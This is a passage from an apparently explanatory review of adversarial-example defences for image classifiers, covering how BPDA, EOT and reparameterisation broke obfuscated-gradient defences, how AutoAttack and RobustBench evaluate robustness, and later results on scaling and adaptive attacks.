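| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 76.7% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | L2, about 4 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

The claimed figures come from different attacks. The attack behind the 32.8% figure had a slightly larger limit on the size of the change, and the attack behind the Defense-GAN range had no limit.

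### A stand-in on the backward pass

Many defences transform an image x with a function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f, so the output is f(g(x)). Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of f by the derivative of g. If g rounds its input, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays at its starting point.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards, but replaces g with a smooth function h when it computes the gradient. Defences that clean up an image usually change it only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then let h be the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

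∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In practice, the attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies the resulting step to the untransformed one.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and a classifier of two pixels has the margin m = u₂² − u₁² − 0.3, where u₁ and u₂ are the rounded values. The answer is correct while m is positive. The image is (0.24, 0.56), and the budget is 0.031. One BPDA step of size 0.02 goes as follows:

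1. Round the image to (0.2, 0.6). The margin is 0.36 − 0.04 − 0.3 = 0.02, so the classifier is right.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the rounded values, (−2u₁, 2u₂) = (−0.4, 1.2). The true derivative of rounding would multiply this by zero. BPDA multiplies it by 1.
3. Move each original pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the margin, which gives (0.26, 0.54).
4. Round again. The classifier now receives (0.3, 0.5), the margin is 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.3 = −0.14, and the answer is wrong.

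Rounding turned a change of 0.02 in each pixel into a change of 0.1 in the classifier's input. It does protect some pixels, such as one at 0.21, which can't reach the threshold at 0.25 within the budget. But if pixel values are spread evenly, about 31% are close enough to a threshold to cross it in the direction the attacker wants, and each of those moves by 0.1. The average shift is 0.031, the same as without rounding. For a linear classifier with thousands of inputs, rounding therefore barely weakens the best possible attack, even though it removes the gradient.

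The gradient in BPDA is approximate, but Athalye and colleagues found that its errors average out over many steps. A poor stand-in for the defence can make the attack fail, but any success is real because the attacker tests the finished image on the real defence. The attack also works better when the search runs the real defence forwards and uses the stand-in only backwards. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

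### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Thermometer encoding was meant to break that linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, digit k of the row is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel either leaves these digits unchanged or flips one, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The defence therefore came with its own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the encoded values. Seven steps of LS-PGA produced the adversarial examples for training, and the attack was also used to test the finished network.

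Buckman et al. (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that the encoding raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" reported that, on CIFAR-10, examples transferred from a network with standard adversarial training reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the accuracy under LS-PGA. A white-box attacker can also run a transfer attack, so robust accuracy was at most 67%.

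For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass with

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding these values up gives the original digits. (The printed formula rounds them down, which would make almost every digit zero.) For a pixel at 0.62, again with ten levels, the stand-in has a slope of 1 for the first six digits and 0 for the other four. The pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the classifier's gradients for those six digits. If that sum is negative, the attacker lowers the pixel to raise the loss. Lowering it by 0.03, to 0.59, flips the sixth digit from 1 to 0.

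Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection.

The adversarially trained version kept some robustness. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. Standard adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget. Adding the encoding therefore appeared to improve robustness by about 33 points under LS-PGA, but reduced it by 17 points under BPDA.

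Athalye and colleagues attribute the lost robustness to the attack used in training. Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the changes its attack finds. Suppose LS-PGA raises an image's loss to 0.3, while the worst change within the budget would raise it to 3. At a loss of 0.3, the network still gives the correct class a probability of 74%, so training has little to correct. The worst change would cut that probability to 5%, but it never appears in the training images. Training on FGSM examples fails in the same way but more completely, so LS-PGA was evidently the better attack to train on.

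The comparison doesn't show whether the encoding itself also does harm. Training a thermometer-encoded network on BPDA examples would separate the two effects. If that network reached 47%, the weak training attack would explain the whole loss.

### A detector that its own attack could not fool

Sometimes an attacker can ignore a bad gradient. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours, measured inside the network. Known adversarial examples had higher LID than ordinary images, which suggested that LID could be used to detect adversarial examples.

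The detector's inventors tried to evade it by adding a penalty for high LID to the CW attack, and reported a success rate of 0%. The penalty has a derivative, but it is misleading because it only shows how to change the distances to the current nearest neighbours, and moving the image changes which neighbours are nearest.

Athalye and colleagues left out the penalty and ignored the detector. They made high-confidence adversarial examples, which push the wrong class's logit well above the others. Within a budget of 0.015, these reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. Their summary table gives 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, perhaps because it also counts the few examples the detector caught in the defence's favour.

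The inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, so the attack doesn't refute a claim of robustness. But it does weaken the evidence that the failed evasion attempt gave for the detector being hard to fool. It also raises the possibility that a high LID is a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples.

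### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence applies a different transformation t each time it classifies an image. An example that fools it once may fail the next time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here E is the average over all transformations the defence might apply. At each step, the attacker draws k of them at random and averages their gradients.

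Suppose that raising a pixel raises the loss at an average rate of 0.1, but the rate in single runs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient from one run has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 runs increases this to 74%, and averaging 100 runs to 98%. Errors also partly cancel across steps, so a long attack can succeed with few runs per step.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, keeping large values more often than small ones, and enlarges the surviving values to compensate. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) tests it with an iterative attack that averages 10 gradients at each step. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the pruned network's accuracy was 76.7%, while the same network without pruning scored 31.0% under the equivalent attack. But adversarial examples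 made on the unpruned network, without any knowledge of the pruning, reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%, 26 points lower than the direct attack did. The paper explains that iterative attacks on the pruned network are noisier and need much more computation, which amounts to saying that the direct attack was weak.

Athalye and colleagues also averaged 10 gradients per step, yet they reduced accuracy to 9% at 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, so the difference can't be due to the number of samples. The original attack took only four steps at this budget. Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a numerical fault that made gradients explode when the defence divided by numbers close to zero. The fault probably occurs where the defence scales up the values it keeps, because it divides by the chance of keeping them.

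Randomness also complicates the scoring, since a defence could give the wrong label on one run and the right one on the next. Athalye and colleagues repeated the SAP test, counting an attack as successful only if all 10 runs gave a wrong label, which favours the defence. Accuracy was still below 10% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a defence for ImageNet that enlarges a picture from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then adds a random black border to bring it to 331. The paper calls an attack on all 12,528 possible patterns "computationally impossible" and instead reports an attack on a fixed set of 21.

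On images that all the networks they tested had originally classified correctly, this attack left one of them, Inception-v3, with the following accuracies:

| Attack on 21 patterns | On those 21 patterns | On random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| CW | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The two iterative attacks almost always fooled the 21 patterns, but their examples often failed on other patterns. Both attacks look for small changes, so they tend to stop soon after crossing the boundary, which leaves little margin for a different pattern. FGSM uses its whole budget in one step and fits the chosen patterns less closely. The lowest figure in the original evaluation, 32.8%, therefore came from FGSM, the crudest attack.

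EOT doesn't need to cover all 12,528 patterns at once, because a new random sample at each step stops the attack from specialising in any fixed set. Using EOT, and again applying the strict 10-out-of-10 rule, Athalye and colleagues reached the chosen target class for every image and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at 0.031. They also argue that making an attack slower, so that finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one, doesn't make the network more robust.

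The defence had done well against attacks that were not designed for it. Combined with ensemble adversarial training, it came second of 107 defences in a 2017 contest, scoring 0.924 against 156 attacks. Ensemble adversarial training alone scored 0.773. Each defence faced the same pool of adversarial images, so these scores measure resistance to general-purpose attacks, not to an attack that samples the random patterns.

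Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences which inject random noise often get most of their apparent robustness from obfuscated gradients, and that checking for the usual five warning signs can't rule this out. Athalye and colleagues had not claimed that their diagnostic tests would cover every case.

### Image transformations and the narrower claim

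Some defences combine randomness with operations that have no derivative. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, rounding pixels to 3 bits, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches that resemble the input, chosen from a database of one million patches of unmodified photographs.

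Guo and colleagues credited the strength of total variance minimisation and quilting to their randomness and lack of a derivative. An attack can handle the randomness with EOT and the missing derivative with BPDA. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression, and both methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues considered. The attack also made the classifier predict the chosen target class every time.

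Guo and colleagues had tested a less informed attacker, who has the network's weights but doesn't know about the transformation. They call this the gray-box setting, and their headline result is that the best defence stops 60% of strong gray-box attacks. A white-box attack doesn't contradict that result. Guo and colleagues also told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process.

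That may well be true, but it narrows the claim. Guo and colleagues wrote that a transformation with these properties makes an attack difficult even for someone who knows both the classifier and the transformation, and the white-box result counts against that. Keeping the patch database secret could still help in practice, but how much would depend on how hard the database is to guess or copy, which the gray-box experiments don't measure.

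Another objection is that Athalye and colleagues usually broke the parts of a combined defence separately. They accept this, but reply that combining weak defences does not usually produce a strong one unless there is a reason to think that each covers the others' weaknesses.

### Gradients through long loops

PixelDefend is meant to make an image more like those its classifier was trained on. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time and picks the most probable value within a set distance of the original. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 such choices, each depending on earlier ones.

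*PixelDefend* (2017) reports that an ordinary network with its defence kept at least 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under every attack tried. The paper also tested an attack on the defence and network together, backpropagating through all the defence's choices. This took about 10 hours for 100 images, and the gradients vanished, so the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. The paper takes this as one sign that adversarial examples for the full system are hard to find, but it releases the code and invites others to try.

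Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip PixelDefend's loop on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues also reduced it to below 10% with a quite different method, a search that doesn't use gradients. Combining PixelDefend with standard adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Reparameterisation avoids a loop in another way. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged:

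x = h(z), where g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defended output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z and compute gradients without passing through g at all.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed, seems well suited to this method. Its generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image that looks like the training data. For each input, the defence searches for the z whose image is closest and classifies that image instead. An ideal search would leave every image that G can produce unchanged, so h can be G itself. The attacker then solves

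minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a mistake. This is the weighted sum from the CW attack, restricted to images that the generator can make. On MNIST it found an adversarial example for every image, with a mean L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist even among the generator's own images, and forcing an input to look like training data can't remove them all.

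The same examples failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect and often replaces one of the generator's images with a slightly different one, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to return to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images and left 55% accuracy. Reparameterisation still gave the clearest argument against the idea behind Defense-GAN.

The successful changes were also large, with L2 sizes up to about 4, which is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. The original evaluation had allowed changes of any size and still fooled only 30% of images on the most vulnerable version and under 5% on the strongest, so its search must have been failing. The attack's failure on the remaining 55% of images may reflect some real robustness within the L2 budget, or the identity function may be a poor stand-in for the generator's search. Athalye and colleagues presented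 Defense-GAN on MNIST as an open challenge for other attackers.

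## Is a fixed set of automated attacks enough?

Athalye and colleagues broke defences by building a new attack for each one, which takes skill and time. AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model. Croce and Hein proposed it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* as a minimum test for new defences, and it has become the usual way to score them. Newer attacks seem to lower its figures very little on networks with informative gradients, but it can overstate robustness by ten points or more on other networks.

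### PGD without a step size

Ordinary PGD requires choosing a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Large steps overshoot the highest points of the loss, while small ones may never reach them. The loss also tends to stop rising after a few steps, so running PGD for longer doesn't necessarily make it stronger.

Auto-PGD, the first component of AutoAttack, adjusts the step size as it goes. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and carries over part of each movement into the next. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size in either of two cases:

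- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since then.

After the attack halves the step size, it resumes from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints at which it can halve the size come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a budget of 8/255, the first 22 steps have a size of 16/255. If the attack halves the size at each of the first four checkpoints, it is down to 1/255 after step 70, so the search shifts from exploring widely to refining its best result.

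Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD. Auto-PGD's main benefit is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each network. Most of the models on which it clearly lost were ones where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. PGD with such large steps behaves much like a random search, so its success suggests that those networks' gradients were misleading.

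### A loss that ignores scale

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin used in the CW attack.

The two networks in the earlier distillation example had the logits (5, 1, 0) and (500, 100, 0). Their DLR losses are −4/5 and −400/500, both equal to −0.8. Because they have the same loss at every image, they have the same gradients, and the attack takes the same steps on both. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences.

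On the individual models Croce and Hein tested, the plain margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR that aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class. Targeting can make the attack much stronger. On one defended network, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted version.

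### A boundary search and a search without gradients

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, as the original CW attack does. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It takes gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. Like the DLR attack, it tries nine target classes.

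Square Attack uses no gradients. It randomly changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change if the network's scores move closer to a mistake. It repeats this up to 5,000 times. Misleading gradients can't affect it, although random search is usually less efficient than following gradients when good ones are available.

An image that survives all three gradient-based attacks goes through 19 runs of 100 steps each. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed on, so a weak network takes much less time to test than a strong one.

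### Any success counts

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network classifies five unmodified images correctly, and the attacks have these results:

| Image | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooled | Correct | Correct | Correct | No |
| 2 | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | No |
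| 3 | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Correct | No |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | No |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

No single attack brings accuracy below 60%, but the four together bring it to 20%, because they succeed on different images. A real attacker can try all four, so their average accuracy of 70% overstates robustness. That average is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack at random and gives up if it fails.

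### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and, for 48 of them, found lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack found accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original paper reported, but that paper's attack used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

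They also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Standard adversarial training and its close variants held up best. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 each lost less than five points. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked tenth at 44.04%, ahead of several later methods that had claimed much higher accuracy. But training on adversarial examples did not guarantee robustness, as one of the four defences below shows. The middle columns give accuracy under each attack alone, in per cent.

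| Defence | Reported | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| New training loss alone, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Training for certified robustness, MNIST | 96.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 |

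Bilateral adversarial training changes both the images and their labels during training. Accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss was slightly higher than the original paper had reported, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it by another 40 points. Someone who improved only the step size and kept the cross-entropy loss would have confirmed the paper's claim.

In the second defence, Pang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy training loss. The network's accuracy was 93.52% on unmodified images and 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, but 0% under DLR. A smaller network that combined the same loss with adversarial training kept 43.48%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' network, so its robustness probably came from the adversarial training.

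The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output jumps when a small change alters which values are largest, so gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. FAB found none, and Square Attack did better than all the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% robust accuracy was still far too high. Croce and colleagues later reduced it to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts.

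For the MNIST network, a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, so it overestimates the true figure by at most 0.64 points. AutoAttack can therefore estimate robust accuracy closely, though few networks have a proof tight enough to confirm this.

Every component fell well short of the best single attack on at least one model. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for DLR.

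### The leaderboard and its entry rules

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the ranking reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, for example because they round the pixels
- models that make random choices when classifying an image
- models that run an optimisation loop for each image, as Defense-GAN does.

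They argue that these designs mostly make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack evaluates them reliably. The leaderboard's accuracy therefore depends partly on excluding them. A high rank is good evidence of robustness for an eligible model, but AutoAttack results for an ineligible model aren't comparable.

Each RobustBench entry needs a public paper and trained weights shared with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Entries without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since this suggests masked gradients. In that case, the maintainers try further attacks and invite others to do so. They aim to show the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, so they also list any lower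 figure from an outside attack.

### From 44% to 75%

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 98 models by July 2026. The top entry comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), which modified a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024). All the results below are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

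| Year | Method | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | With synthetic images | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | With more synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The share of test images on which an attack succeeds, or which the network gets wrong anyway, has fallen from 56% to 25%. All five networks use some form of adversarial training, and much of the improvement came from training on more images.

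Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unmodified images. Bunzel reports 99.5% accuracy for the best ordinary classifier, so the top robust network makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of that gap comes from architecture. Averaged over the whole leaderboard, robust networks are 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

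### How solid is the top entry?

MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network without changing its weights. If an internal value a lies close to its channel's average μ, the step replaces it with the average:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Here σ is the channel's standard deviation, and α sets the width of the band. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, an attacker who moves a value from −0.1 to 0.1 doesn't change the output, which is 0 both times. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the average carry little information about the label, but that attackers can exploit them.

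The step also has a gradient of zero inside the band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They ran two checks on a much smaller network. With α = 0.2, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, from 57.37% to 60.30%, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on gradients. They also designed an attack that avoids changing the values MeanSparse would erase. Accuracy was 53.56% under this attack and 53.89% under ordinary PGD, both above the 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse.

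These checks leave room for doubt about a gain of 1.57 points. On the small network, Square Attack was much weaker than Auto-PGD, which cut accuracy to 50.37%, so the Square Attack result is weak evidence about the images that decide the final score. The adapted attack still computes the gradient of its main loss through the masked step. BPDA, which would treat that step as the identity on the backward pass, is a more direct test. Amini and colleagues also chose the α that gave the highest robustness under attack, which can favour settings that weaken the attack. Even if the whole gain disappeared, the underlying network would still have its robust accuracy of 73.71%.

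### Would larger networks close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which, for perfect synthetic data, is:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

L is the loss under attack (mixed with some loss on unmodified images), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, a and b are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E are both higher for lower-quality synthetic data.

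The formulas implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the compute used to train it. With about the same training compute, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. With more compute, a larger network reached 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited training on perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

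The estimate assumes that trends fitted to today's networks continue over nine more orders of magnitude, with the same training method and family of architectures. A better method could change those trends. The estimate is much stronger evidence that simply scaling up this method is too expensive than it is of a ceiling at exactly 90%.

### When the attack fools people too

Bartoldson and colleagues also examined whether the remaining errors were really due to the network. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then labelled the originals.

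An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people who labelled it gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. In the others, no clear object remained.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formulas predict. That implies they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly, compared with about 89% of the original versions. By that reckoning, the attack accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.5% human error rate, and small, blurry pictures account for the rest.

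The study tested three researchers who knew its purpose, and they don't represent people in general well. They also saw the attacked images first. The attack targeted the network, so the result doesn't show how well people would resist an attack designed for them. Still, the basic finding is easy to verify by looking at the images, and it means that a budget of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the correct label.

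Invalid images don't account for most of the network's failures. Removing them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 images that the study counts as valid.

### How close do attacks come to the best known change?

AttackBench measures the attacks themselves. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of their attacks found, and use it as the reference. They then plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, once for the attack under test and once for the reference, and compare the areas under the two curves:

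optimality = (R − area for the attack) / (R − area for the reference)

R is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds, which is a flat line at the accuracy on unmodified images. If R is 0.09, the reference has an area of 0.03 and the attack has an area of 0.036, the attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.054/0.06, or 90%.

Every attack had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, the L-infinity results included:

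| Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 97.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 94.6% |
| FGSM | 62.9% |
| CW | 62.5% |

CW scored low partly because of the limit on passes, since Carlini and Wagner's own experiments allowed up to 200,000 steps. Auto-PGD comes close to the reference, which supports its central place in AutoAttack. But no attack reached 100% under any distance tested, so even the best one misses some smaller changes that another finds. The reference is only the best known result, so the true smallest change may be smaller.

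An attack's score also depends on the code used to run it. The original version of Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, but the version in ART, a popular software library, scored 77.5%. The gap was even larger under the L1 distance, at 90.9% against about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced that difference to ART's default of starting the attack from five points instead of one, which uses up the allowed passes before the attack can look for smaller changes. On ImageNet, two versions of Auto-PGD with different default losses differed by 58 points under L-infinity. Running one version of the code on every model, as a leaderboard can, avoids this problem, but it remains when a paper only names its attack.

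### Shortened versions

The full AutoAttack is slow on large, robust networks, so researchers often run less of it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four attacks, but only on 1,024 images. If about half the images survive, the 95% margin of error is 3 points either way. That margin is small enough to tell a robust network from a fragile one, but it is larger than the 1.57-point gap between the last two records on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

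Other researchers drop some of the attacks. Amini and colleagues used only the two forms of Auto-PGD in most of their experiments on smaller networks, after finding that the results almost matched AutoAttack's. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formulas to results from 40 steps of PGD with the margin loss, which tend to be about one point too high. They used the full AutoAttack for their final networks.

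A small, consistent error does little harm when comparing similar networks, but using a shortened set of attacks on a new kind of defence is risky. On the k-winners-take-all network, leaving out Square Attack would have raised the measured accuracy by more than 10 points. Leaving out this gradient-free attack is safe only if the network's gradients are informative, which is part of what the test is meant to check.

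### Do newer attacks lower the figures?

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses a program to choose the attacks. The program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that bring the largest improvement per extra step. On 45 leading RobustBench defences, the resulting set gave a lower robust accuracy than the best known evaluation in 29 cases. AutoAttack's numbers are therefore often slightly too high.

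Other researchers have measured only tiny differences on strong networks. Adding the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues lowered the scores of two of the leading entries in 2021 by 0.01 and 0.06 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reported that a newer attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack on the top models of the leaderboard. Corrections this small barely affect the progress from 44% to over 70%.

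This agreement applies to networks that meet the leaderboard's conditions. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defence that compares an image's internal features with typical features for each class. It builds some of those typical features from the network's first guesses, so a small change to the image can change them abruptly. Wang warns that an ordinary gradient-based test would give a false sense of security, and therefore adds attacks on several smoother substitute models to AutoAttack. One substitute removes the new component and leaves the original classifier, whose gradients an attacker can still use.

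## Why do defences that pass standard tests fall to tailored attacks?

AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every model, so a defence can score well because of some feature that none of the four can handle. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads the finished defence's paper and code, works out what is stopping the search, and changes the loss or the procedure to get around it.

By 2020, many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and weakened every one using only well-known techniques. The defences were chosen for the variety of their ideas and the paper reported on all of them, so the result doesn't come from selecting easy targets. Twelve of the thirteen teams that developed the defences confirmed the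 findings.

In their chapters, Tramèr and colleagues describe three of the thirteen original papers as having no explicit adaptive evaluation, so their claim that nearly all had tried adaptive attacks is slightly overstated. The other ten did try adaptive attacks, but poor ones.

### An attack that stopped too soon

One of the thirteen defences trains several small networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the incorrect classes, so that a change that fools one network should fail on the others. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 0.031.

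Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it had as little room for error as the five-step attack on the cascade networks. Two other results also suggested a problem with the evaluation. Iterative FGSM did better than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start, and the defence scored higher than a leading adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the attack and ran it properly. Each row of the table includes the changes above it.

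| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Repeated runs of the boundary attack | 0% |

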